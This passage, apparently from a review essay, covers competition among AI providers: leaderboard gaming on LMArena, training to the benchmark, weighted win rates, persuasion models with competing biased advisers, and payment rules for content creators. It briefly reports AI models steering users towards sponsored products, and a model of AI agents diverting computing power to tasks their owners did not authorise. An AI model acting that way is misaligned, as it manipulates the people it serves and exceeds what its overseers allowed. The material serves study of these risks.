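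The top of the ranking has become much more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the 10th, 20th and 50th models fell by 53%, 61% and 66%, respectively. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Some narrowing is likely on any list that grows, since the 50th best of 400 models will usually be closer to the top than the 50th best of 100.

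People also spread their use over more models. Raman and colleagues measured this on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many developers. They calculated the *effective number* of models, which is the number of equally popular models that would produce the same concentration of use. It rose 2.4-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, and the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the traffic. However, OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, and software picks the model for some of its traffic.

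Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not show that leaderboards caused any of this. Developers share published research and compete for the same customers, so their models might have converged without a public ranking. There is no similar group of developers without a leaderboard to compare them with. The ratings also can't show whether the remaining differences between models matter much to users.

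### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can also climb the ranking without building a better model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models. It found that a few developers had tested many private versions of their models on the site and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The paper's conference version reports that a developer that had tested 27 private versions then made only one model public, which ranked second.

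Even if 27 versions were equally good, their estimated scores would differ by chance. The highest would on average be about two standard errors too high, so a developer that published only that score would tend to overstate its model's quality. The same *winner's curse* affects any leaderboard with noisy scores, because ranking first depends partly on luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that halving the overstatement of the top score takes about four times as many test questions.

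LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the effect on Arena is small, because visitors keep voting after a model's release and the new votes gradually correct its score. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also points out that a much larger figure of over 100 points came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues chose the amount of variation themselves. That objection is fair, but at the early 2026 spacing of three points per place, even 11 points could lift a model three or four places near the top.

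New votes remove the luck from a score, but if the 27 versions really differ, the developer can still release the one that voters like best, and its advantage will last. LMArena considers this a benefit, since testing helps developers find their best models. It is a benefit if voters' preferences match what users need, but Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick shows how the two can differ. According to the blog post *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), the entry was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation, and it gave longer answers with more emojis than the model that developers could download.

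Singh and colleagues also found that some developers got far more of Arena's data than others. They estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined. To test how much this data helps, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge. The experiment therefore shows that Arena's data can help a model with Arena-like questions, but not how many places the model would gain on the leaderboard, where humans vote.

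Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena and had complained to LMArena, the site's operator, that its model appeared too rarely. LMArena says any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it helped Cohere test nine in early 2025. It also says it deliberately shows the strongest models more often to give visitors better answers.

In its reply, LMArena announced that its rules would state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, and that it would mark which models it had retired. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. These changes address luck and unequal access, but they don't include Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, to publish the score of every version tested. The programmer Simon Willison made the same complaint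 about LMArena's first response, arguing that while failed versions stay hidden, developers have a strong incentive to submit many, and the public can't see how often they fail. Private testing was still available when Hays and colleagues wrote in March 2026.

### Why near-copies can pay

Hays and colleagues study a simpler tactic that works even if every version stays public. A developer submits the same model several times, or several nearly identical versions, and hopes that one does well.

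Singh and colleagues entered identical copies of a model on LMArena's leaderboard, and one ranked several places above the other. LMArena objected that the scores, 1069 and 1054 in one example, were within each other's margin of error. But the ranking had no ties, so chance still decided which copy came higher.

Suppose ten developers each submit one model, all equally good. Each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits five copies instead, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. A copy also changes the scores of other models, because they compete against it, and this could help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that the effect on scores becomes negligible with enough models and votes. An extra copy therefore benefits the developer whenever the model has a realistic chance of winning a ranking the developer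 cares about and the developer isn't already certain to win it.

They then simulated votes using Arena's published scores from January 2026. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The gains were largest in categories such as coding, where pairs of models averaged fewer than 30 comparisons, and for models with many close rivals. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing.

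These simulations assume that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If they don't, a model's rank can also depend on which opponents it faces. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), adding ten copies of the model most favourable to a given competitor usually raised that competitor by one to seven places, and by as many as 15.

### Asking developers to rank their own models

To remove the benefit of copies, Hays and colleagues propose a rule called *You-Rank-We-Rank*. Each developer ranks its own models before the voting. The operator then lowers a model's score if a model that the developer ranked above it has done worse:

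$$\check R_j=\min\{\hat R_k : k=j,\ \text{or the developer ranked } k \text{ above } j\}$$

Here $\hat R_k$ is the score estimated from votes, and $\check R_j$ is the corrected score. Suppose a developer submits two copies and ranks copy A first. If A scores 1500 and B scores 1520, both get a corrected score of 1500. If A scores 1520 and B scores 1500, the scores stay the same. Either way, the developer's best corrected score is A's own score, so the developer gains nothing by submitting B. The correction works even if the operator doesn't know that the models are copies.

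In the simulations, copies brought almost no gains under this rule. The overall ranking also became more accurate, unless developers made very large mistakes in ranking their own models.

A developer may still have a reason to misreport how its own models rank. Suppose its best model is closed, and a slightly weaker one with downloadable weights could lead the ranking of open models. If the developer truthfully ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will lower the open model's score too. Hays and colleagues show that applying the correction separately within each ranking solves this problem, although two models could then appear in a different order on different lists. If developers don't know which of their models is better, the operator can ignore their ranking wherever the votes already make the order clear.

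The rule is harder to apply when models arrive over time. A developer could submit one copy, wait for its score, then submit another and rank it above the first, repeating this until a copy scored well by chance. The rule also doesn't stop developers from training models to please voters, since those models win their votes fairly.

### Training for the test

Benchmarks with fixed questions create a similar problem. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on the kind of question a benchmark contains, without making it much better at anything else. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) ask whether this kind of competition can reach an equilibrium.

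In their game, each developer has a model whose true ability the benchmark's operator can't see. The developer chooses an amount of benchmark-specific training $e$, at a cost $c(e)$, and receives a reward $R_r$ for finishing in place $r$. Each additional unit of training raises the score by less than the one before, and a weaker model needs more training than a stronger one to reach the same score.

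If the game has a pure equilibrium, nobody does any extra training and the ranking reflects true ability. The argument starts at the bottom. A developer that stays in last place gains nothing from training, so it does none. The developer just above can then stop training too without losing its place, and the same reasoning continues up to the top. This outcome is stable only if no developer can profit by overtaking the one above it:

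$$c(e_r^{\text{req}})\ \ge\ R_{r-1}-R_r$$

Here $e_r^{\text{req}}$ is the training that the model in place $r$ needs to overtake the one ranked just above it. Suppose moving up to first place is worth 6 and the training needed costs 1. The developer in second place trains its model and takes the lead, and its rival trains in response. Eventually one of them stops because the race costs too much, and the other can then cut back too. Overtaking becomes cheap again, and the race can restart.

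Chen and colleagues prove that a benchmark has no pure equilibrium if the benefit of overtaking a competitor outweighs the effort. Their conclusion that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium goes further than this proof, because they didn't examine mixed equilibria or measure what a place on a real benchmark is worth to a developer. The condition is plausible when models have similar scores, however. In their experiment with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on a test of common sense, 18 extra training steps of only eight examples each were enough to change the ranking.

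They recommend *tune-before-test*, in which the operator gives every model the same benchmark-specific training before scoring it, so that every score already includes any easy gains. After 3,000 steps of this training, changing the models' order would take at least another 384,668 steps. That figure comes from curves fitted to the training results of a single family of models, with size standing in for ability, so it is only a rough guide to contests between different developers. The method also costs the operator money for each model, and some developers may not allow outsiders to train their closed models. It would be hard to use on Arena, where visitors can ask anything.

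Raman and colleagues' contest can reach a pure equilibrium more easily because it rewards win rate, which rises gradually with quality, whereas rank changes suddenly when one model overtakes another. The softmax and hardmax rules differ in the same way. Even with win rates, one of their examples has no pure equilibrium when tiny differences in quality decide most votes.

### Counting wins or counting value

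In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study what happens when users can choose a different model for each task. They note that Arena's Max service passes each prompt to one of several models and scores higher than any single model. Users who can switch between models benefit if the models have different strengths, but a developer that maximises its win rate may prefer a model that is fairly good at everything.

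Suppose there are two tasks, and an existing model is worth 5 to users on each. A new developer can build a model with a total value of 12, divided between the tasks however it likes. Users choose between the models on each task by the softmax rule, with a temperature of 1.

| New model's value on each task | Average win rate | Average win rate weighted by value | Average value users get |
|---|---|---|---|
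| **6 and 6** | 73% | 4.39 | 5.73 |
| **12 and 0** | 50% | 5.99 | 8.48 |

A developer that wants the highest win rate makes the all-round model, because users would choose it over the old one on both tasks. Users would be much better off with the specialised model, because they could use it for the task it excels at and keep the old model for the other. Donahue and Raghavan therefore propose a *weighted win rate*, a value-weighted payoff that leads the developer in this example to specialise.

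They prove that a strong enough newcomer maximising its win rate will always spread its value so that it wins equally often on every task, and that users would then be better off under the weighted win rate. Weaker newcomers may specialise anyway. With a total value of 8, the new model would win 27% of the time if it were equally good at both tasks and 48% if it put all its value into one.

The gap in the table is so large partly because the developer can move value between tasks without limit. Donahue and Raghavan also tested a more realistic case, using existing models' real scores on 13 benchmark tasks, with a maximum of 10 per task. A hypothetical new model designed for win rate scored between 6.1 and 10 on every task. Another, designed for weighted win rate, scored 10 on twelve tasks and zero on the other. The second model still gave users more value overall, but the two were far more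 alike than in the example.

When two existing developers make small improvements, win rate rewards both most for improving on the same task, the one where they are most evenly matched. Raman and colleagues found that real developers improved most where they were behind, perhaps because a weak skill is easier to improve. Under the weighted win rate, two developers whose strengths differ enough work on different tasks.

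This doesn't always help users. Suppose one model is worth 5 and another improves from 1 to 4 on the same task. The second model is still worse, but users now choose it by mistake 27% of the time instead of 2%, so the average value they get falls from 4.93 to 4.73. Both the weighted and the ordinary win rate would still reward the second developer for this improvement.

To use the weighted win rate, a leaderboard would have to ask visitors to rate answers, for example from 1 to 10, as well as choose between them. People rate answers less reliably than they choose between two, which is why leaderboards ask for a choice. A developer could also train a model to get high ratings, as El and Zou trained theirs to win over an audience.

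## When does competition alone serve users well?

A developer competing for votes or clicks gains whenever people choose it. Some providers also care what users do afterwards, such as whether a doctor prescribes a sponsor's drug or a voter backs a certain candidate. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies such providers. It shows that, under certain conditions, a user who can consult several providers, none of which shares the user's goals, does about as well as with one that shares them completely.

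### Two lawyers and a judge

The model builds on *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. An informed sender decides in advance what it will reveal in each situation. The receiver knows this plan, draws the correct conclusions from what the sender reveals, and then acts. Collina and colleagues extend the theory to several AI providers and multi-round conversations. Each provider commits to a *conversation rule*, which fixes how its model will respond to anything the user might write. A provider's payoff depends on the facts and on what the user does, not on whether the user consulted it.

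In one example, two lawyers with opposite biases advise a judge. Both lawyers know whether the defendant is guilty, but the judge does not. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 points for convicting a guilty defendant, 1 for convicting an innocent one and none for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 points if an innocent defendant is acquitted, 1 if a guilty one is acquitted and none for a conviction.

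Suppose each lawyer plans as if the judge would listen to nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because an uninformed judge convicts everyone. The defence lawyer reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. Guilt and innocence are then equally likely when the judge hears "innocent", and this judge acquits when undecided.

| What the lawyers disclose | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer | Judge |
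|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| **What suits each one alone** | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| **Everything** | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

In the second row, the judge does no better than with no information, so opposite biases are not enough to help the judge if the advisers ignore each other.

Neither of the first two rows is stable once the lawyers respond to each other. If nobody discloses anything, the defence lawyer gains 0.67 by disclosing everything. If each lawyer follows the plan that suits them alone, the prosecutor gains the same amount by disclosing everything. For every verdict, the lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's, so whenever the judge averages less than 2, the lawyers together do too, and at least one of them gets less than under full disclosure. That lawyer can bring about full disclosure alone, because the other cannot undo it. The judge therefore gets 2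 in every equilibrium. One such equilibrium is for both lawyers to disclose everything, since neither can then hide anything.

### The general guarantee

The providers' payoffs do not have to add up exactly to the user's. Let $u(a,y)$ be the user's utility from action $a$ when the facts are $y$, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be provider $i$'s. Collina and colleagues assume *approximate market alignment*, which means that there are weights $w_i\ge 0$ and a constant $c$ such that, for every action and every set of facts,

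$$\Bigl|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

Nobody has to know the weights. They only have to exist.

If a perfectly aligned provider could always lead the user to the best action, the user's expected utility in any Nash equilibrium is within $2\varepsilon$ of what that provider would give. The proof follows the courtroom argument. Any provider could switch to the perfectly aligned rule, and the user would then act the same way whichever provider had switched. In equilibrium no provider gains from this switch, so the weighted sum of their utilities does not rise. That sum tracks the user's utility to within $\varepsilon$ both before and after the switch, so the switch could raise the user's utility by at most $2\varepsilon$.

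The guarantee is informative only if the fit is good. Even a constant, with no providers, can match the user's utility to within half of its range, and $2\varepsilon$ then equals the whole range.

In a second version, the user tests all the providers and then signs up with the best one, as a company might before signing a contract. The same bound holds, even if an aligned provider could not always lead the user to the best action. A provider that offered the perfectly aligned rule would win the user if the others offered anything worse.

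Collina and colleagues suggest two reasons why a market might meet the condition. One is that commercial biases cancel out. If each drug company sponsors a medical model that favours its own products, and all the relevant companies take part, the average of their goals is the doctor's goal. The biases cancel only if the doctor always prescribes one of the drugs. No company profits when a patient needs no treatment, so the companies share a bias towards prescribing something.

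For example, suppose 60% of patients need a drug, two companies sell equally good ones, and the doctor splits prescriptions evenly between them. The right treatment is worth 1 to the patient, and each company's payoff is the patient's benefit plus 3 for each sale. If both companies' models reveal nothing, the doctor prescribes to everyone and each company gets an average of 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1 per patient. If one model identified the patients who needed no drug, each company would get 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Both companies therefore withhold this information, and 40% of patients take a drug they do not need.

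The other reason is that developers may all aim at the user's goals and miss in different directions, so their errors average out. Collina and colleagues calculate how many models this takes if the errors are independent. With ten actions, ten possible states of the world and utilities between 0 and 1, it takes 415 models to be 95% sure of an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. Few markets have that many developers, and companies that train on similar data will probably make similar errors.

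### Do combinations of models match people better?

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of models comes closer to a target than any single model does. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios as an everyday person would, and treated these ratings as the user's utility. To stand in for providers, they used the same model with 100 reworded versions of the prompt. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. In a similar test on films, with people's average ratings as the target, the reduction was about 75%.

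A plain average of the film ratings did worse than the best single version. This counts against the idea that errors simply average out, because rewording a prompt leaves the model's biases in place. Collina and colleagues also used nine language models' answers to American opinion surveys. Weighted combinations again matched individual respondents better than the best single model did.

These tests are only indirect evidence for the condition. They measure average error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error. They also measure models' output about films or politics, while the theorem concerns what providers want users to do. A model's output could match a user's taste in films perfectly, and its provider could still use it to steer the user towards a sponsor's film.

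In a separate simulation, up to six providers with assigned goals competed to advise one user. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and often better. In most cases, adding a second provider significantly improved the user's outcome.

### Many users with different goals

A market may suit one user's goals but not another's. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users, each of whom picks one provider. It compares a *personalised* market, where a provider can commit to a different conversation rule for each user, with an *anonymous* one, where it must use the same rule for everyone. A chatbot that remembers its users is close to the personalised case, while a model that anyone can download is close to the anonymous one.

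Their *weak market alignment* condition has two parts. Each provider's utility must be roughly a sum of separate terms, one for each user's action:

$$U_j\approx\sum_i\lambda_{j,i}\,F_{j,i}(a_i,y)+c_j,\qquad u_i\approx\sum_j w_{j,i}\,F_{j,i}(a_i,y)+c_i'.$$

Here $F_{j,i}$ measures how much provider $j$ likes what user $i$ does, and $\lambda_{j,i}\ge 0$ is how much the provider cares about that user. The right-hand condition is the earlier one applied to each user separately, with weights $w_{j,i}\ge 0$.

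In a personalised market that meets this condition, every user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned provider in every equilibrium. If one user were doing badly, some provider would gain by offering that user a better rule, without affecting anyone else. Only some of the providers have to meet the condition, so the guarantee still holds if badly misaligned competitors enter. However, the perfectly aligned provider in this comparison has only the information that all the providers meeting the condition have.

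In an anonymous market, the same condition can leave every user badly served. Collina and colleagues prove this with an example, which the following numbers illustrate. Two providers know a secret number between 1 and 200. Each of two users gets a payoff of 1 for naming it and 0.01 for declining to guess. A blind guess is worth 0.005 on average, so an uninformed user declines. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 names the number and 2/3 if user 2 declines. Provider 2 gets 1/3 if user 2 names the number and 2/3 if user 1 declines.

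| | Each user gets | Each provider gets |
|---|---|---|
| **One rule for all, both providers silent** | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| **A separate rule for each user** | 1 | 0.33 |

If each provider must use the same rule for all users, a provider that revealed the number would inform both users, and its payoff would fall from 2/3 to 1/3, so silence is an equilibrium. If providers can use a separate rule for each user, provider 1 gains by telling only user 1, and provider 2 gains by telling only user 2. Both users then learn the number, and both providers do worse than if they had stayed silent.

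Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in the anonymous market, because if both providers reveal the number, neither can keep it secret by withholding it alone. But both providers prefer the equilibrium in which they stay silent, and nothing in the model moves them away from it.

*Strong market alignment* rules out this failure when providers can reveal everything they know. It requires each provider's utility to be roughly a weighted sum of the users' utilities, with no negative weights, and each user must have a positive weight for at least one provider. No provider then benefits from keeping anyone ignorant. If conversations are too short for full disclosure, a provider can use one round at the start to ask who the user is, then tailor the rest to that user. Users have no reason to lie in their answers.

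This protection is fragile. Collina and colleagues give an example in which a provider serves one user perfectly until a second user arrives whom it wants to keep uninformed. The provider then stops informing either user, and the first user's utility falls from 1 to 2/3. Because the example has only one provider, it does not show how often competitors would let this happen.

Survey data suggest that the strong condition is also much harder to meet. Collina and colleagues treated demographic groups as users and language models as providers, and assumed that each model wanted people to choose the answers it considered likely. The fitting error was about 30–40% larger for the strong condition than for the weak one. The strong guarantee also allows a larger loss when no provider gives much weight to a group. With a single model, the error for the worst-covered political group was multiplied by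 about 7 for the best model and by more than 10,000 for the worst. Adding one or two models greatly reduced this factor, while religious groups needed four or five models in total.

Without competition, personalisation can harm users. Collina and colleagues note that earlier work on persuasion found that a single sender can use private messages to exploit each receiver separately. Their own results support personalisation only in markets where users can easily switch to another provider.

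### When providers can lie at a cost

All these guarantees assume that providers commit to their rules. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) drops this assumption. Its senders learn the facts and then report whatever suits them, but bigger lies bring larger penalties, for instance in reputation or legal risk.

Suppose a buyer must decide whether to buy a product worth $\theta$ more than the alternative. Before any report, $\theta$ follows a standard normal distribution. The buyer should buy only if $\theta$ is positive. A sender who favours the product gets $\theta+1$ from a sale, and one who opposes it gets $\theta-1$, which is usually negative. Reporting $r$ reduces a sender's payoff by $(r-\theta)^2$.

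In the least informative equilibrium that Sanesi and Vaccari consider with only the favourable sender, the sender reports 0.39 whenever $\theta$ lies between −0.39 and 0.39, and tells the truth otherwise. The buyer trusts a report of 0.39 and so mistakenly buys every product worth between −0.39 and 0. The sender does not lie about products worth less than −0.39 because it would lose more by lying than it would gain from the sale.

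If the opposing sender also reports, both sometimes lie when $\theta$ is between −0.39 and 0.39. The buyer now rejects some good products but buys fewer bad ones, and does better overall. Sanesi and Vaccari prove that the buyer benefits from the second sender whenever the two senders are mirror images of each other. The buyer also benefits when the senders are unequal, provided lying is costly enough for the second. That sender then makes few false claims but still limits the first sender's lying.

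A sceptical buyer may not need the second sender. Suppose the buyer ignores any report below 1. For a product worth less than 0, the favourable sender would have to lie by more than 1, which would leave it worse off than telling the truth. For a product worth between 0 and 1, the sender gains by reporting exactly 1. The buyer then makes no mistakes, which is impossible with two opposed senders.

Whether competition helps depends on how trusting the buyer would be without it. Sanesi and Vaccari assume that a report does not become more persuasive merely because many types of sender use it, which selects the case where the buyer is trusting. This assumption is reasonable, but it is not a finding about how people behave, and the case for competition is weaker for buyers who are already suspicious.

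Better decisions for the buyer can also lower *total welfare*, which includes the senders' own gains and the cost of their lies. In one of the paper's examples, the favourable sender gains $\theta+0.8$ from a sale, the opposing one gains $\theta-0.1$, and lies are 17.5 times as costly as before. A lone favourable sender misleads the buyer when $\theta$ is between −0.1 and 0. The extra sales add 0.0219 to the three parties' combined payoffs and the lies cost 0.0186, so deception raises the total by 0.0033, or about 0.2%. This cannot happen if the opposing sender's stake is at least as large as the favourable one's, and competition then raises both the buyer's welfare and total welfare once the opposing sender's lies are costly enough. A regulator who counts the senders' gains may therefore have to choose between helping users and raising total welfare.

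### How well do the assumptions fit practice?

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their user is unrealistically capable. The user knows every provider's conversation rule and how likely each possible fact is, and draws the correct conclusion from every conversation. The paper also proves a version for a less perfect user, who reports honest beliefs and chooses among actions by a softmax rule, but its bound is useful only for extremely long conversations. With two possible actions, the bound guarantees that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the truth, with 95% probability, only after about 120 trillion rounds. Real conversations may work far better than this worst case, but the theorem does not prove that they do.

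People also often consult just one model. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured how often models could steer people towards choosing sponsored products, compared with the 20% expected by chance. In every condition that involved persuasion, all five models had rates well above 20%, and the differences between models were not statistically significant. In the subtle condition, the rates ranged from 28.7% to 50.6%. The defence lawyer gets even a perfectly rational judge to acquit two thirds of defendants, so successful steering does not prove that people reason badly. The results do suggest that switching to another model would not protect a user if the same sponsor paid for both. If different sponsors paid for different models, comparing their answers could still help.

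When all providers share a bias, none of them offsets it. For example, every provider that earns money from usage may want longer conversations, and no positive weighting of such providers removes this preference. Some harms also fall on everyone. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents may divert computing power to tasks the owners did not authorise. Diversion makes useful computing power scarcer and more valuable, which draws agents back to productive work. But it also raises the risk of a loss that hits all humans, and this loss reduces the return to production more than it reduces the agents' reward for diversion. The market can then settle at either low or high diversion. Pinter's central estimates point to low diversion for now, but they rest on parameter values suggested by AI models.

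The commitment assumption is reasonable for a model whose weights are public. It fits less well when a company runs its own model, because the company can change the model or its hidden instructions after users have finished testing. Collina and colleagues point out that it fits even less well for models that remember past conversations and adapt their behaviour.

All the providers in their first model also know the same facts. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) studies senders who each know a different part of the truth, such as academics recommending their own students for a single job. In this setting, the receiver can get honest reports and the highest possible payoff by committing to a partly random way of choosing. The user must then commit instead of the providers, and may find it hard to make that promise believable.

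### Why competition works here and fails elsewhere

The market in which every platform exaggerates meets the condition of Collina and colleagues exactly, because its value-weighted payoffs add up to what users receive, just as the lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's. Yet users in that market get no more than they would by choosing at random. Either lawyer in the courtroom can credibly reveal everything the judge needs, whereas each platform describes only its own product and cannot commit to describing it honestly. Knowing that all the platforms want a sale does not help users, because it only gives them reason to ignore every claim.

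In the licensing game, too, payoffs add up to user welfare under the hardmax rule, but providers can gain by business stealing, whereas a lawyer in the persuasion model gains nothing from being the one who informs the judge. Each licensing platform can also offer only one generator from a fixed catalogue, so none can serve every user type well alone. In the persuasion model, by contrast, any provider could offer the perfectly aligned rule.

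The optimistic results therefore apply best to users who can test providers before relying on them. A hospital could run several diagnostic models on past cases with known outcomes, compare their answers and find out who sponsors each model. It could also require notice before a model changes. A shopper who reads one persuasive recommendation has none of these protections, even if dozens of companies competed to write it.

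## Can a better allocation rule recover what competition loses?

Most users cannot test providers thoroughly before relying on them. The operator of a feed or marketplace can protect users by changing the rule that determines which providers they see or what providers earn. Some proposals fix a single weakness, such as near-copies on a leaderboard or exaggerated reports to a user's agent. Others redesign the whole rule, and these differ in how much the operator needs to know.

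### Sometimes showing nothing

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, whose providers compete for exposure, started from four conditions for treating providers fairly:

- An item worth nothing to a user never reaches that user.
- Two items worth the same to a user have the same chance of reaching that user.
- These chances do not depend on which other users are present.
- The best item for a user has a higher chance than any worse item.

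Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz also wanted every game to have a pure equilibrium. They proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions if it always shows the user something. Their proof uses a game like the rock-paper-scissors example. When two providers offer different generators, each has one user type to itself, and the provider shown more often to the third type gets more exposure. If the rule favours the better generator for that type, the losing provider can always gain by switching. Only a coin toss between the two would stop the cycle, and that breaks the fourth condition.

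Their solution, the *Shapley mediator*, sometimes shows nothing. It applies the Shapley value, a standard method for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Imagine that the providers arrive in a random order, and each gets credit for how much it raises the value of the best item available to the user. A provider's chance of reaching that user equals its average credit over all possible orders. If the values of the $N$ items are $v_1\le v_2\le\dots\le v_N$, with $v_0=0$, the item in position $j$ has the probability

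$$p_j=\sum_{m=1}^{j}\frac{v_m-v_{m-1}}{N-m+1}.$$

In practice, the platform can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and pick at random among the items worth at least that much. If there are none, it shows nothing. With two items worth 0.9 and 0.8, the user sees the first 50% of the time, the second 40% of the time and nothing 10% of the time.

This rule gives the game a potential function, which adds up, for each user, the value of the best item, half the value of the second best, a third of the value of the third best, and so on. The competition therefore always settles into an equilibrium. This is the only rule that meets the four conditions, guarantees an equilibrium, and shows the user an item with probability equal to the best item's value.

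The mediator helps in the three-user game described earlier, where a provider paid for exposure chose an item that left users with 2.0 in total instead of 2.6. Under the mediator, that item would get the provider 0.7 displays on average and the alternative gets 1.6, so the provider switches and users' total rises to 2.145. The total stays below 2.6 because the mediator sometimes shows users the weaker item or nothing.

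This loss can be much larger. Suppose every available item is worth 0.1 to a user. The mediator shows one only 10% of the time, so the user gets 0.01 on average instead of 0.1. As the items' value falls, the ratio between the best possible welfare and actual welfare grows without limit. The ratio also has no limit under the hardmax rule when providers compete for exposure. The mediator is better suited to advertisements that interrupt an app, where users prefer to see nothing. If an uninterrupted screen is worth 1, the ratio is at most 4, and Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz put the limit at 1.76 using numerical calculations.

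An operator using the mediator must know what each item is worth to each user on an absolute scale, while the hardmax rule requires only how the items rank for each user. If the operator underestimated every value by half, hardmax would make the same choices, but the mediator would leave the screen empty more often.

### Paying creators for what they add

An operator can also keep its ranking and change how it pays creators. *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines payment schemes that pay at least as much for better content as for worse content and never pay a creator more because a rival improved. In most such schemes, the total payment also never falls when someone's content gets better. Payments for exposure and for engagement both fit this description.

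These schemes can crowd creators onto the majority's taste. Suppose three users want football videos and one wants chess videos. Two creators each choose one topic, and a video on the right topic is worth 1 to a user. The table compares payment for exposure with payment for what each creator adds to user welfare:

| Creators' choices | Pay for exposure | Pay for contribution | Users served |
|---|---|---|---|
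| **Both make football videos** | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0 and 0 | 3 of 4 |
| **One makes football, one chess** | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 4 of 4 |
| **Both make chess videos** | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1 of 4 |

When exposure determines pay, a chess creator gains by moving to football, since half of the three football users is more than the one chess user. Both creators then make football videos, and user welfare falls from 1 to 0.75. When contribution determines pay, two football creators earn nothing, because either could leave without any user losing out. One of them therefore switches to chess, and everyone gets a suitable video.

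The second scheme works because the total payment for football falls from 3 to 0 when a second creator arrives. Yao and colleagues prove that schemes whose total payment never falls cannot solve the problem in larger markets of this kind. Under those schemes, all creators serve the majority in the only equilibrium, and users who each see $K$ items get at most about $K/(K+1)$ of the best possible welfare, or about half with one item and five sixths with five. The Shapley mediator has the same weakness. In the example, it gives two football creators 1.5 displays each, so neither would switch to chess.

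To pay for contribution in general, the platform ranks the items for each user by score, $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge s_n$, and sets $s_{n+1}=0$. Let $r_k$ be the attention the user gives to position $k$, so that the user's total benefit is $\sum_k r_k s_k$. The creator in position $i$ earns

$$\sum_{k=i}^{n} r_k\,(s_k-s_{k+1}).$$

Each creator's reward is exactly what the user would lose if that creator's item disappeared and the lower items moved up. Suppose a user gives the first position attention of 1, the second 0.5 and the third none, and three items score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The user's benefit is 1.3. Without the best item it would be 1.1, so its creator earns 0.2. The second creator earns 0.1 and the third earns nothing. Yao and colleagues call this a *backward rewarding mechanism*, because a creator's reward depends only on its own score and the scores ranked below it.

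User welfare minus production costs is then the game's potential function. Any change a creator makes that benefits itself also raises this total, and the content choices that maximize the total are an equilibrium. Creators may still settle at a worse equilibrium. Suppose one user wants sport and another wants music. Creator X can make a sport video worth 0.6 or a music video worth 1, while creator Y can make a sport video worth 1 or a music video worth 0.6. If X makes sport and Y makes music, users get 1.2 in total. X earns 0.6 and would earn only 0.4 by switching to music alone, and the same is true of Y switching to sport. Neither switches, although users would get 2 if both did. The earlier guarantee of at least half the best possible welfare still applies when production is free.

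The operator needs accurate scores and a good estimate of how much attention each position gets. If it can measure only total welfare, Yao and colleagues suggest searching for better weights by changing one slightly, simulating how creators would respond, and keeping the change if welfare rises. How well this works depends on how accurately the simulation predicts creators' responses.

In their own simulations, ten creators competed for places on five-item lists, with artificial users in one test and users based on MovieLens film ratings in another. Paying for contribution generally gave higher welfare than paying for exposure or engagement, even when the attention weights were inaccurate. Most of the improvement went to users with less common tastes. The advantage was smaller when creators were penalized for moving away from their usual content.

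Creators may dislike how unpredictable their pay would become. If someone copied a successful video exactly, neither the original creator nor the copier would earn anything for users who see only one item. Copying would therefore be unprofitable, but it could be an easy way to harm a rival.

### Giving neglected users more weight

Creators may overlook a group of users because they do not know it is poorly served, while the platform has data on all its users. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, model creators who try small random changes and keep those that do not lower their reward. Such creators can get stuck at a worse outcome even when the game has a good equilibrium.

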